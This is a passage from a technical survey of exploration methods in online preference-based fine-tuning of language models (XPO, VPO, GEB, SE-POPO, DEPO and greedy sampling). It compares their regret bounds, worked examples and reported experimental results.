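Xie and colleagues' own algorithm, exploratory preference optimisation (XPO), contains no explicit error bar. In each round, it draws one response from the current policy and another, ỹ, from the reference. After raters have labelled the pair, the next policy minimises

Σ DPO loss + α Σ log π(ỹ_i | x_i),

where both sums run over all rounds so far and α sets the degree of optimism. The extra term lowers the probability of responses that came from the reference.

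In offline learning, a very similar term with the opposite sign acts as a form of pessimism, raising the probability of baseline responses. Xie and colleagues point out this reversal, and the derivation of VPO explains it. A policy that rarely gives the baseline's responses implies a reward function under which other responses are much better. Pessimism penalises reward functions with a high achievable value, which pulls the policy towards the baseline, while optimism favours them and pushes the policy away.

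The DPO loss limits how far the policy can move away from the data. Moving away raises the loss where comparisons have already established a difference in reward, but not where nobody has compared the responses.

In the two-response example at β = 0.02, XPO switches from the reference policy to π* after one round. The first comparison is almost certainly between two copies of the worse response, so the DPO loss is the same for both candidate policies. But the log-probability of that response is about −0.002 under the reference and −18.75 under π*, so any positive α makes the learner choose π*. From the next round on, nearly every pair contains one copy of each response, and the labels show which is better.

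A large α can prevent the learner from accepting what the comparisons show. Suppose the two responses are equally good. Each comparison counts against π* by about 0.031 on average, while the extra term favours it by 18.75α. If α is above about 0.0017, the learner keeps the wrong policy indefinitely. The log-probability grows in proportion to 1/β, so α has to shrink with β, as it does in Xie and colleagues' theorem, which also makes α smaller for longer runs.

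XPO's guarantee depends on coverability, C_cov. This is the largest probability ratio between any candidate policy and the best data-collecting distribution, chosen with full knowledge of the candidates. In the example, that distribution gives each response about half the time, so C_cov is about 2 for every small β. The largest ratio between a candidate and the reference is instead exp(1/(8β)), or about 268,000 at β = 0.01. For N candidate policies, XPO needs about C_cov log N/ε² comparisons, up to logarithmic factors and a constant that is exponential in the reward range. This bound has no explicit factor of exp(1/β).

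Coverability can still be huge for a language model, because a policy class that can concentrate on any text has a C_cov as large as the number of texts. The theorem also assumes that training finds the exact minimum of the loss. The extra term makes the loss non-convex even for simple policies, and Xie and colleagues expect the minimum to become harder to find as β falls, although exploration is most useful at small β.

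Drawing one response in each pair from the reference helps the learner correct overestimates. Suppose the reference gives A and B equally often, and A is worse than B by 0.3, but the reward model rates it 0.3 higher. At β = 0.02, a learner that draws both responses from its own policy compares A with A for hundreds of thousands of rounds, so it can't correct even this error. If the second response comes from the reference, half of the pairs compare A with B.

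The online version of VPO does draw both responses from the current policy. Cen and colleagues use the same reversed sign, with the average taken over a fixed baseline policy. For linear rewards, they prove a regret of order

exp(2C + C/β) √(κdT),

where C bounds the size of the reward weights and κ, the largest ratio of the baseline to the reference, is 1 if the two are the same. With C = 1 and β = 0.1, the exponential is about 163,000. This is an upper bound, so it doesn't prove that VPO explores badly, but it doesn't rule out the exponential delay that exploration is meant to prevent.

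| Method | Where the labelled responses come from | Labels needed for a gap of ε, without constants and logarithms of T |
|---|---|---|
| KL-UCB | Optimistic policy (one scored response) | d_E log N/(βε) |
| KL-UCB for comparisons | Current and previous optimistic policies | d_E log N/(βε) |
| Main policy with enhancer | Plain-estimate policy and exploring policy | d²/ε² |
| XPO | Optimistic policy and reference | C_cov log N/ε² |
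| VPO, online | Optimistic policy (both responses) | exp(4C + 2C/β) κd/ε² |

These are theoretical bounds. Whether the bonuses developers actually add to neural networks lead to new responses is a separate question.

### What optimism costs while it collects

An optimistic learner has to try many responses that turn out to be bad. Suppose one response to a prompt has a well-measured reward of 0.7, and the reference gives it 90% of the time. A thousand untested responses share the other 10%, and each has a true reward of 0.2. At β = 0.02, a bonus of 1 makes the policy give untested responses almost exclusively. With the error bar √(21.2/N) from the offline example, capped at 1, the learner has to try each untested response about 70 times before it mostly returns to the known one. That is 70,000 tries, each earning 0.5 less reward than the known response, for a total loss of 35,000. A learner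 using the plain estimate could have avoided nearly all of that loss.

If one of the thousand responses had a reward of 1, finding it would add 0.3 to the reward of every later response to that prompt, which would make up for the reward lost to exploration after about 117,000 more responses. Exploration loses much less reward if the responses share features, because testing one then gives information about the others.

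Cen and colleagues observed a mild form of this trade-off in a simulation with ten responses and β = 1, averaged over 50 runs. With a suitable α, online VPO had slightly more regret than the plain estimate during the first 100 iterations, but less in the long run.

How much a bad response matters during exploration depends on who receives it. If paid raters judge responses before release, a bad one wastes a label, but if the feedback comes from users of a deployed model, they get the bad response. Regret is measured the same way in both cases.

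Developers can avoid part of the problem by releasing a different policy from the one that collects the data. After XPO's first round in the two-response example, the policy almost always gives an untested response, so it is useful for collecting comparisons but risky to release. Xie and colleagues' guarantee applies to the best policy from any round, chosen with validation data, which is not necessarily the last one. Xiong and colleagues also use a validation set to choose among the main policies, and they never release the enhancer.

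A developer could also collect data optimistically and then train the final policy pessimistically on all of it. The pessimistic bound depends on the error bars for π*'s responses, and in penalised problems optimistic collection eventually covers those responses. This is because each round's gap equals β KL(π_t ‖ π*), where π_t is the collecting policy. If the regret is at most 2S/β, the average divergence from π* is at most 2S/(β²T). With S = 500 and β = 0.1, this is 0.1 after a million rounds. By Pinsker's inequality, which relates KL divergence to differences in probability, the collecting policies then differ from π* on at most about 22% of the total probability on average. The data therefore represent most of π*'s responses well, and a pessimistic final policy can be trained on them without the bonus for untested responses.

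## Do the exploration bonuses in use lead to exploration?

XPO and similar methods replace explicit error bars with one extra term in the training loss. Whether that term makes a model try unfamiliar responses depends on its exact form. The choice of which responses people compare then affects whether the model learns anything from the new labels.

### A bonus that cancels out

The exploration bonus is meant to favour reward functions with a high achievable value, so the natural choice is the maximum KL-penalised value, max_π J_β(π; r). This equals the average of β log Z(x) over prompts. Li, Oh and Li (2025) prove in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* that this bonus does not affect the policy.

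The proof writes the reward as DPO does, r = β log(π_r/π_ref), leaving out the constant for each prompt. Then exp(r/β) is π_r/π_ref, and

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) × π_r(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) = Σ_y π_r(y | x) = 1.

The bonus is β log 1 = 0 for every policy, which leaves the ordinary DPO loss.

Suppose the reference policy gives response A 90% of the time and B 10%, and nobody has yet compared A with B. At β = 0.1, three reward functions fit the data equally well:

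| Reward function | Reward of A | Reward of B | Bonus | Gibbs policy gives B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B is worse | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.490 | 0.6% |
| B is better | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.607 | 69.1% |
| B is worse, both rewards raised | 0.617 | 0.317 | 0.607 | 0.6% |

The bonus is larger for the second function than for the first only because of the overall level of the rewards, which comparisons don't fix. Adding 0.117 to both rewards in the first function gives it the same bonus and leaves the policy unchanged, so the bonus gives the learner no reason to try B. DPO's way of writing the reward shifts every function so that its bonus is exactly zero.

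Li and colleagues extend the result to other penalties, where the outcome can be worse. With the usual KL penalty, the bonus pushes the policy neither toward the reference nor away from it. With a forward KL penalty, the same bonus becomes −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is highest when the policy equals the reference, so it discourages exploration.

### Published bonuses and the lemma

VPO and XPO build on this best value, as does SELM, the method in *Self-Exploring Language Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024). All three modify it, as Li and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix. VPO requires the reward to average zero under a baseline policy, and SELM subtracts the reward of a response drawn from the reference. If VPO's baseline is the reference, either change turns the bonus into β KL(π_ref ‖ π_r). In the example, this bonus is 0.020 if B is worse and 0.077 if B is better, and raising both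 rewards by the same amount no longer changes it. With enough weight on the bonus, the learner tries B.

XPO's extra term, which lowers the log-probability of responses from the reference, differs from this bonus only by a constant and a scale factor. The lemma therefore doesn't contradict XPO's guarantee. The proof by Xie and colleagues splits a policy's gap into two parts. One is the average of β log π − β log π* on reference responses, which the extra term lowers. The other is the error in the predicted reward difference between the policy's responses and the reference's, which the comparisons control.

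Li and colleagues object that VPO's implementation uses rejected responses as the baseline, although the average reward of those responses need not be zero. Any fixed baseline can be given an average reward of zero, because preferences don't determine the overall level of the rewards, but the set of rejected responses changes during training. Li and colleagues also argue that these adaptations work only for the usual KL penalty. That is true of the simple log-probability form, but centring the rewards works more generally. If rewards average zero under the reference policy, its penalised value is zero, so the best penalised value is positive whenever the best policy differs from the reference. This holds for whichever of these penalties the learner uses.

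### The General Exploratory Bonus

Li and colleagues' own repair, the General Exploratory Bonus (GEB), changes the reward inside the bonus so that it also depends on π_ref. With the usual KL penalty, the result is

E_{y∼π_ref}[u(y)],

where u is positive and falls as the policy's probability π(y | x) rises. They test three choices, which up to constants are −π, 1/π and arctanh(1 − π). Choosing 1 − log π instead gives the bonus of XPO and SELM, so GEB includes the earlier methods as special cases.

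Their definition of optimism is a condition on derivatives. The bonus must favour raising a response's probability more strongly, or oppose it less strongly, the less often past policies gave that response. In practice, the reference stands in for the past policies. All versions of GEB meet this condition, but the condition does not guarantee exploration, as the two-response example shows:

| Policy | Gives B | Bonus with −π | Bonus with −log π | Bonus with 1/π |
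|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 10% | −0.82 | 0.33 | 2.0 |
| Gibbs policy if B is worse | 0.6% | −0.90 | 0.53 | 19.1 |
| Gibbs policy if B is better | 69.1% | −0.35 | 1.09 | 3.1 |

The first two bonuses are highest for the policy that tries B, but the third is highest for the policy that almost never gives B, because 1/π is very large when π is very small. The condition varies the reference's probability while holding the policy's fixed, but the two probabilities are equal at the start of training.

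The bonus also doesn't depend on the comparison data, so a response that the reference model rarely gives earns the same bonus whether people have compared it a thousand times or never. In the experiments, Li and colleagues applied the bonus only to rejected responses, to avoid lowering the probability of preferred ones. It therefore pushed the model away from responses that had already lost a comparison more directly than towards uncertain ones.

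The main experiments collected data in three rounds on UltraFeedback prompts, and a reward model supplied the preferences. The win rates below are against each starting model, on held-out prompts and with the usual KL penalty.

| Method | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, no bonus | 78.4% | 73.1% |
| SELM | 77.6% | 74.2% |
| XPO | 79.7% | 72.4% |
| VPO | 78.6% | 71.6% |
| GEB, range over three versions | 79.7% to 81.0% | 74.3% to 75.0% |

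GEB beat plain DPO by one to three points. The results for the older bonuses were mixed. Li and colleagues give no error margins for these figures.

A second experiment was a better test of exploration. Li and colleagues took 17,000 maths problems, removed those that Qwen2.5-7B could solve within two attempts, and trained on the remaining 12,000, using an exact checker instead of a reward model. They then measured how often at least one of 16 attempts was correct.

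| Test | DPO | GEB, range over three versions |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 89.8% | 92.8% to 93.0% |
| OlympiadBench | 57.8% | 64.6% to 65.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 23.2% | 28.2% to 29.5% |

As the theory of exploration predicts, the gains are larger here, where the starting model rarely finds correct answers. Li and colleagues did not run XPO or the other bonuses on this task, so the improvement may not be specific to GEB. Evidence that GEB made responses more varied is weak. In the main experiment, GEB's responses had lower probabilities under the reference, but the share of distinct four-word sequences was 84.2% for DPO and 84.2–84.5% for GEB.

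### Comparisons that leave the uncertainty in place

Even a bonus that favours uncertain responses can lead to useless comparisons. Online VPO's bonus depends on how uncertain each response's reward is relative to the baseline policy, but the method draws both responses from its current policy. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) proves that this mismatch can stall learning.

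Their first example has one response with a reward of 1 and two with a reward of 0. The reference policy gives all three equally often, and in the simplest case the baseline policy always gives the good one. The first pair has a 4/9 chance of containing only bad responses. If it does, the data don't link the good response's reward to the others. The bonus favours reward functions under which some policy does much better than the baseline, so the learner gives the good response the lowest allowed reward and at least one bad response the highest.

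With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the next policy gives the good response with probability below 1 in 22,000, so the next pair almost certainly consists of the two bad responses again. Li and Yan prove that, with probability at least 16%, the policy stays at least 1/2 below the optimum for up to ½ exp(1/β) rounds. That is about 11,000 rounds at β = 0.1 and 243 million at β = 0.05.

The exponential factor in Cen and colleagues' regret bound for online VPO therefore reflects a real delay for some baselines. The proof assumes a baseline that gives the good response more than half the time, so it doesn't cover a baseline equal to the reference.

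The obvious fix of drawing the second response from the baseline, as XPO does with the reference, can also fail when the reference's usual responses are very poor. In Li and Yan's second example, rewards range from 0 to R. The reference nearly always gives a response with a reward of 0 and rarely gives two others, with rewards of R and R − 2. If R = 10, both good responses beat the poor one more than 99.9% of the time. Neither may lose in thousands of comparisons, and the learner then gives both the maximum reward. At β = 0.1, its policy chooses each half the time and scores about 0.93 below the optimum.

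If the reference gives each good response with probability 1/κ, this can last for up to the smaller of κ and ½ exp(R) rounds. The formal result is weaker than the numerical example suggests, since it guarantees a gap of only 0.01, with probability 1/64. It is consistent with XPO's guarantee, whose constant grows exponentially with R. It also does not apply directly to SELM as published, because SELM replaces the reference with the latest policy after each iteration. Xie and colleagues also allow some changing opponents in a general version of XPO, such as a random choice among past policies.

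Li and Yan's algorithm makes the bonus and the comparisons refer to the same difference in reward:

1. Draw one response from the previous policy and one from the current policy, and have people compare them.
2. Fit a reward function to all comparisons, with a bonus for the best penalised value *relative to the current policy*.
3. Use the Gibbs policy of that reward function in the next round.

The next comparison is then between the new policy and its baseline, so the labels test the predicted improvement. The baseline also improves during training, which avoids long runs of comparisons against a very poor response.

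The regret grows roughly as

κ^β T^((β+1)/(β+2)),

multiplied by a polynomial in R, log T and the number of responses. In general, κ limits how strongly the reference can favour a worse response over a clearly better one. Raising it to the power β makes it almost harmless when β is small. For κ = 1,000,000 and β = 0.1, the factor is about 4, whereas the regret in the second example can grow in proportion to κ.

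Regret grows faster than the usual √T, with an exponent of 0.52 at β = 0.1 and 0.67 at β = 1. Li and Yan conjecture that this is unavoidable for any method without exponential factors. But KL-UCB achieves logarithmic regret with no factor of exp(1/β) when rewards are between 0 and 1, so faster growth could be unavoidable only for larger reward ranges. Li and Yan's theory also covers just one prompt with a finite list of unrelated responses, so its polynomial factor would be enormous for a language model.

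### When one response almost always wins

Very unequal responses cause trouble because the logistic function is nearly flat when the gap in reward is large. Comparisons are used to estimate the win probability σ(z), where z is the gap. A small error in that estimate becomes an error in the gap that is larger by a factor of 1/σ′(z), where σ′(z) = σ(z)(1 − σ(z)). For large gaps, this slope falls roughly as exp(−z), so widening the gap enough to raise a win rate from 99.99% to 99.999% hardly changes what people observe.

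| Gap in reward | Better response wins | Slope σ′ | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 16 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 20 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.10 | 38 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 602 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 88,000 |

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the gap between two rewards is at most 1 and the problem barely arises. But with a gap of 1, the better answer wins only 73% of the time, which is unrealistic for a question with one correct answer. If people choose the right answer 99.9% of the time, the gap must be 6.9.

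Xie and colleagues called exponential dependence on the reward range R intrinsic to the Bradley-Terry model. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, prove that a learner can avoid this dependence by choosing better opponents. For example, the win rates of responses with rewards of 9 and 10 differ by 0.008 percentage points against an opponent with a reward of 0, but by 23 points (50% and 73%) against an opponent with a reward of 9, which makes the two responses easier to distinguish.

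The SE-POPO algorithm works in about R stages. Each stage has a fixed opponent policy, which in the first stage is the reference policy. In each round, people compare a response from the current policy with one from the opponent. The learner then minimises the DPO loss with a bonus for a high predicted win rate against the opponent, instead of a bonus for a high reward. At the end of the stage, a random mixture of the stage's policies becomes the next opponent.

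Early stages don't need precise rewards. If the best response almost always beats the opponent, the learner only has to find one that wins, say, 95% of the time, and that response's reward is already 2.9 higher than the opponent's. Repeating this raises the opponent's quality by a constant amount per stage. Once the opponent is good enough that the learner's response y beats it by at most 1 in reward, win rates are a reliable guide. For an opponent's response y′ and the best response y*, Chen and colleagues prove that

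r*(y*) − r*(y) ≤ 20R × [P(y* ≻ y′) − P(y ≻ y′)].

Reaching a gap of ε in true reward takes about dR⁷ log N/ε² comparisons in total, where d is the number of features and N the number of candidate reward functions. XPO's bound on penalised value contains exp(4R) instead of R⁷. At R = 5, exp(4R) is about 485 million and R⁷ is 78,125. The improvement relies on the restrictive assumptions that preference probabilities are linear in known features and that β shrinks faster than 1/√T. Because of the assumption about β, the theorem doesn't cover training with a fixed, moderate penalty.

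Chen and colleagues found the full bonus too slow to compute because it requires new samples from the policy at every training step. Their practical version drops the part that needs these samples and only lowers the probability of the opponent's responses, much as XPO does. Both methods produced responses about 4% longer than DPO's, which Chen and colleagues attribute to lowering this probability. Longer texts tend to be less probable under the reference model, so the lower reference probabilities that Li and colleagues measured for GEB don't by themselves prove that the model found new content.

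### A bonus computed from past comparisons

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) return to an explicit error bar in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Their method, DEPO, represents a pair of responses by the difference z between their feature vectors. It then calculates the error bar from all past comparisons, using the formula for linear rewards, b = c√(zᵀM⁻¹z). The features are the averaged outputs of the frozen starting model's last layer, compressed to 512 numbers. DEPO adds b to the predicted reward gap inside Chen and colleagues' win-rate bonus, so a response that differs from its opponent in an unexplored direction counts as more likely to win. Unlike GEB's bonus, DEPO's shrinks as relevant comparisons accumulate.

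DEPO does not remove the exponential dependence on the reward range, because the constant c has to be large enough to cover the flat part of the logistic curve. Zhang and colleagues claim a better dependence on the data. Their usual bound on regret, measured in win probability, has an exploration term of order d√T. If every round's comparisons cover all d feature directions with an average squared size of at least γ, the main term becomes √(dT/γ). But the theorem assumes that z has length at most 1, so its squared components add up to at most 1 and γ can't exceed 1/d. The new term is therefore at least d√T, and the theorem can improve on the worst case only by constant and logarithmic factors.

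The practical version also weakens the link with uncertainty. To avoid sampling during training, Zhang and colleagues compute b only for pairs that people have already compared. These values don't depend on the policy being trained, so they can't move it towards a new response. They only change the weight of each old pair in the gradient of the bonus, and by at most about 2%, because the method scales b to a typical value of 0.02.

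DEPO nevertheless did best in the experiments. The first two columns give win rates for Llama-3-8B after three rounds, and the other columns show how often a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model solved a programming problem on the first attempt. POPO is Chen and colleagues' method.

| Method | Held-out prompts | AlpacaEval 2 | Easy code | Medium code | Hard code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.5% ± 0.7 | 36.1% ± 0.6 | 57.6% | 14.5% | 8.7% |
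| XPO | 72.9% ± 0.6 | 38.2% ± 0.7 | 58.4% | 15.2% | 9.4% |
| POPO | 73.2% ± 0.5 | 40.1% ± 0.7 | 58.2% | 15.0% | 9.2% |
| DEPO | 74.1% ± 0.5 | 41.6% ± 0.6 | 62.5% | 18.8% | 9.7% |

DEPO's comparisons also covered the feature space more evenly than DPO's. On code, however, DEPO beat DPO by four to five points on easy and medium problems but by only one point on hard ones, where good programs are rarest and exploration should matter most. Because b is small, it is difficult to attribute these gains to the error bar.

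In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, the choice of opponent affected reward more than the choice between DPO and DEPO. The average reward on AlpacaEval prompts after three rounds was 0.21 when both responses came from the current policy, and −2.63 when they came from the previous policy and the starting model. DPO and DEPO differed by only 0.68 on the same prompts. The win rates against the starting model were 92.5% and 91.7%, so they barely reflected the difference in reward.

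## When is it enough to use the reward estimate as it stands?

Exact exploration bonuses take a lot of computation, and the versions developers use, which need less, have had mixed results. Wu and colleagues prove that with a KL penalty it can be enough to leave the bonus out and use the reward estimate as it stands, both with a fixed dataset and while data are still arriving.

### Exploration by the reference policy

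Their online algorithm starts from the reference policy and repeats three steps.

1. Draw one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy, and have someone compare them.
2. Refit the reward model to all comparisons so far by maximum likelihood.
3. Use the Gibbs policy of the new estimate in the next round.

An algorithm that uses the reward estimate as it stands does not measure uncertainty. For rewards between 0 and 1, its regret still grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, as it does for KL-UCB, the optimistic algorithm with an explicit error bar.

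Without a penalty, a learner like this always gives the response with the highest estimate, so one unlucky label can make it drop the best response permanently. A KL penalty keeps every candidate policy random, so the learner continues to explore through the randomness of the reference policy. Since a Gibbs policy can't change any probability by more than a factor of exp(1/β), a response that the reference gives 10% of the time keeps a probability of at least 3.7% at β = 1, however low its estimated reward is.

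Wang and colleagues use this idea in a short proof that doesn't need the eluder dimension, which Wu and colleagues had used. The proof for scored responses is as follows.

- The penalised gap in round t is at most 1/β times the mean squared error of the current reward estimate under some intermediate Gibbs policy.
- That policy gives no response more than exp(2/β) times as often as the policy of any earlier round did. Its mean squared error is therefore at most exp(2/β) times the average over the earlier policies.
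- The learner fitted the estimate to data from those policies. With high probability, the squared errors under them add up to at most 72 log(2NT³/δ), for N candidate reward functions, T rounds and a failure probability of δ. The average is this total divided by t − 1.

Adding up 1/(t − 1) over all rounds gives roughly log T, so the regret is at most of order

(1/β) × exp(2/β) × log T × log(NT/δ).

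Preference comparisons give a bound of the same order. The bound for greedy sampling has exp(2/β) log T where KL-UCB's has the eluder dimension d_E. With a strong penalty, greedy sampling stays close enough to its past data that the eluder dimension doesn't matter.

### How strong the penalty has to be

Greedy sampling has the better bound when exp(2/β) log T is less than d_E. For T = 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, this gives the following thresholds.

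| β | exp(2/β) | Greedy sampling has the better bound if d_E is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 68 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 503 |
| 0.1 | 4.9 × 10⁸ | 4.5 × 10⁹ |
| 0.05 | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ | 2.2 × 10¹⁸ |

The last two rows describe impossible cases. Each round adds at most 1 to the eluder dimension, so it can't exceed 10,000 in 10,000 rounds. In a run of that length, greedy sampling can have the better bound only if β is above about 0.29, however complicated the reward functions are. The threshold is 0.18 for a million rounds and 0.11 for a billion.

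When the penalty is strong, the bound is good, but there is also less to gain from learning. With rewards between 0 and 1, the reference policy's penalised value is never more than 1/(8β) below the optimum. At β = 1, a developer who ignored all feedback would therefore have a regret of at most T/8 over T rounds. With a thousand candidate functions and 95% confidence, the explicit bound for greedy sampling falls below T/8 only after about four million rounds. The constants in the proof are loose, so the algorithm probably learns much faster than the theorem guarantees.

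### Two small simulations

Wang and colleagues compared greedy sampling with KL-UCB on a problem with three prompts, three responses and five candidate reward functions. They ran each method for 5,000 rounds with ten random seeds, at ten values of β from 2 to 0.0005. Under strong and moderate penalties, greedy sampling had substantially lower regret than KL-UCB. Under the weakest penalties, greedy sampling tended to get stuck on worse responses, and KL-UCB did better.

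The direction agrees with the theory, but the position of the crossover probably doesn't. With only nine prompt-response pairs, the eluder dimension is at most about 62 over 5,000 rounds, so the bounds favour greedy sampling only above β ≈ 1. In the simulation, greedy sampling also did better at weaker penalties. One likely reason is that the problem is too small to contain a rare response. If the reference policy gives each of three responses a third of the time, no policy can make a response more than three times as likely, however large exp(2/β) is. This limit doesn't apply to a language model, where some responses are very rare under the reference policy.

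Wu and colleagues ran a simulation with six responses and linear rewards at β = 1. They compared greedy sampling with two bonuses, set by hand to 0.3 and 0.5 times the uncertainty. Greedy sampling had nearly the same regret as the bonuses, though slightly more in later rounds. Wang and colleagues found a clear advantage for greedy sampling at similar penalties. The difference may come from the size of the bonus, since the error bars in theorems are usually much wider than the ones Wu and colleagues used. A wide error bar makes the policy try responses that it could already have ruled out.

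### Why the earlier failures still stand

These guarantees are consistent with the example in which online DPO makes no progress for exponentially many rounds and the one in which a KL-penalised policy moves to a bad response that nobody compared, although both examples seem to contradict them. The reason is different for each example.

The factor exp(2/β) is large enough to allow for the first kind of failure. Suppose a prompt has one response of reward 1, which the reference policy gives with probability exp(−1/(2β)), and all other responses have reward 0. The learner considers two reward functions, the true one and one that scores every response 0. Until the good response appears in the data, both functions fit equally well. A greedy learner may pick the second, whose Gibbs policy is the reference policy, and the penalised value of that policy is about 0.5 below the optimum. With probability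 37%, this shortfall lasts for at least ½ exp(1/(2β)) rounds, which is 74 rounds at β = 0.1, about 11,000 at β = 0.05 and 36 billion at β = 0.02.

Wu and colleagues leave open whether their exponential factor is necessary. Their theorem covers every way of breaking ties between equally good fits, so this example shows that some exponential factor is needed. But the exponent is 1/(2β) in the example and 2/β in their bound. At β = 0.1, the example takes the learner 74 rounds, while the factor in the bound is 485 million. Nobody has shown which number is closer to the factor needed for penalties of about this strength.

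The second kind of failure concerns true reward from a fixed dataset, and here the two sides agree more closely than they appear to. The comparison policy was "always safe", which has a KL divergence of log 2 from the reference because the reference gives the safe response half the time. Converting the guarantee for penalised value into one for true reward therefore adds β log 2 to the gap. Keeping this term to at most ε requires β ≤ ε/log 2, which makes exp(2/β) at least 4^(1/ε), or about a million for ε = 0.1 and a trillion for ε = 0.05. With n comparisons, the guaranteed bound on the loss of true reward thus shrinks only in proportion to 1/log n. The two-prompt version of the example proves that no choice of β improves on this rate. The same theorem therefore implies that greedy sampling approaches the best penalised policy quickly but earns true reward slowly.

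Wu and colleagues describe their offline guarantee as needing only single-policy coverage, but the policy that the data must cover is the reference, not the optimal policy. Every Gibbs policy is within a factor of exp(1/β) of the reference, so data that cover the reference also cover every Gibbs policy, up to that factor. The guarantee therefore in effect requires all-policy coverage, and it carries an exponential factor that KL-PCB avoids through pessimism.

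### The strength of the penalty in practice

The strength of the KL penalty depends on both β and the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by R has the same effect on the policy as dividing β by R, so the factor in the bound is exp(2R/β), where R is the range of the scores. If a reward model's scores for one prompt differ by up to 5, β = 0.05 gives as weak a penalty as β = 0.01 does on the scale used here.

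Nearly all published values of β are in the weak regime. The summarisation experiments described earlier used 0.05 as a standard setting for DPO, and the PPO runs with reward ensembles used values from 0.01 to 0.2. In the final training stage of Tülu 3, a verified answer earned 10 points and the coefficients tested were between 0.01 and 0.1, equivalent to 0.001 to 0.01 for rewards between 0 and 1. DeepSeek's 2025 report on its R1 reasoning models gives a coefficient of 0.001 for R1-Zero. The algorithm also divides each reward by the standard deviation of rewards across answers to the same prompt. When answers are marked only right or wrong, this standard deviation is at most about 0.5, so the penalty is even weaker relative to the raw reward. At β = 0.001, exp(2/β) has 869 digits. DAPO, an open recipe for reasoning models from 2025, drops the KL term, so guarantees that depend on exp(2/β)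 do not apply.

Measured distances lead to the same conclusion. The summarisation policy trained by PPO with an ordinary reward model and a KL penalty ended at a divergence of 9.2 from the reference. Its typical response was therefore about 10,000 times as likely under the trained policy as under the reference, whereas at β = 1 no response could be more than 2.7 times as likely.

The weakest KL penalties are common where a program checks the answers. The reward then has little error to exploit, which reduces the need for pessimism, but an accurate reward doesn't help with exploration. Developers who train this way mostly sample many answers to each prompt, without an uncertainty bonus. That often works, but the theorems about greedy sampling don't explain why.

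### A second condition: accuracy on every response

Even with a weaker penalty, the plain estimate can be enough if its errors are small. Wang and colleagues prove, as a step towards another result, that the penalised gap is at most w²/(8β), averaged over prompts, where w is the largest value of r̂ − r* for a prompt minus the smallest. At β = 0.05, a spread of w = 0.1 on every prompt limits the gap to 0.025, and a spread of 0.05 limits it to about 0.006. The bound has no exponential factor and doesn't depend on which policy collected the data. But it is small only if the estimate is accurate on every response, including the rare ones.

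The two-stage method of Zhao and colleagues relies on this kind of accuracy. Its first stage uses about D²/β² comparisons from the reference to bring the error below β on every response, which is practical only if the coverage coefficient D² is small.

In the example with one rare good response, the two candidate functions differ only on that response, so D² is about exp(1/(2β)). At β = 0.05 this is 22,000, and the first stage needs about nine million comparisons. The exponential dependence on 1/β is now in the theorem's assumption instead of its conclusion. The assumption is still useful because it can hold at a small β if rare responses share their features with common ones.

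Two-stage sampling also suits the way companies collect human judgements. Zhao and colleagues point out that methods combining an old dataset with online learning can need about as many rounds of retraining as there are possible responses. Their method retrains the policy once, between two large batches, so raters don't have to wait for a new model after every few labels. Reward modelling and policy training can then run almost separately.

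### Preferences that no reward can represent

All of these results assume that each response has a reward. A general preference model drops this assumption. It gives a probability P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) for every pair of responses and requires only that P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) and P(y₂ ≻ y₁ | x) add up to one. Such preferences can be circular even when each judge is consistent. If one judge ranks three responses A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two times out of three, and no scores can reproduce this pattern.

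With no reward to maximise, theorists look for a policy that is hard to beat. They set up a game between two copies of the model, in which each side wants its response to win the comparison and pays a KL penalty for leaving the reference. The game has a unique equilibrium, a pair of policies that neither side can improve on alone. Both sides use the same policy there:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) exp(P(y ≻ π* | x)/β),

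where P(y ≻ π* | x) is how often y beats a response drawn from π*. This is a Gibbs policy with a win rate in place of the reward, so the limit of exp(1/β) still applies. If the reference gives A, B and C 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, the equilibrium for the three judges at β = 0.1 is about 60%, 17% and 22%. C more than doubles because it beats A, the most common response. A learner's gap is now the game's value minus what its policy scores against the best opponent, with both penalties counted.

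Wu and colleagues prove that greedy sampling also works here, using the equilibrium of the estimated preferences. The guarantee is much weaker than for rewards. With a fixed dataset from the reference policy, β = 1, a thousand candidate models and 95% confidence, guaranteeing a gap of 0.01 takes about 95 million comparisons, compared with 120,000 under the Bradley-Terry model. Online, their full bound contains exp(9/β). Wang and colleagues reduce this to exp(3/β), or to exp(1/β) in a version that keeps the eluder dimension. At β = 0.1, these factors are about 10³⁹, 10¹³ and 22,026. The algorithm did not change, so improvements of this size suggest that the remaining exponents reflect the proof techniques as much as the difficulty of the problem.

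### Games without pessimism

The paper that introduced χPO contains the impossibility result mentioned earlier, which says that for general preferences without a KL penalty, covering one unbeatable policy is not enough, even with unlimited data. Suppose people are evenly split between A and B, and the dataset contains only those two. A third response, Z, always beats one of them and ties with the other, but the learner can't tell which from the data. The one that ties with Z is unbeatable and well covered by the data, yet the learner can't pick it out, and an equal mix of A and B loses to Z 75% of the time. This can't happen under the Bradley-Terry model, because a tie between A and B would mean that their rewards are equal, so Z would do equally well against both.

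A KL penalty reduces the problem because it penalizes the opponent for using Z more often than the reference does. If the reference gives Z 1% of the time and A and B equally often otherwise, the best opponent can lower the mixed policy's score by only about 0.003 at β = 1 and 0.011 at β = 0.1, but by 0.16 at β = 0.02.

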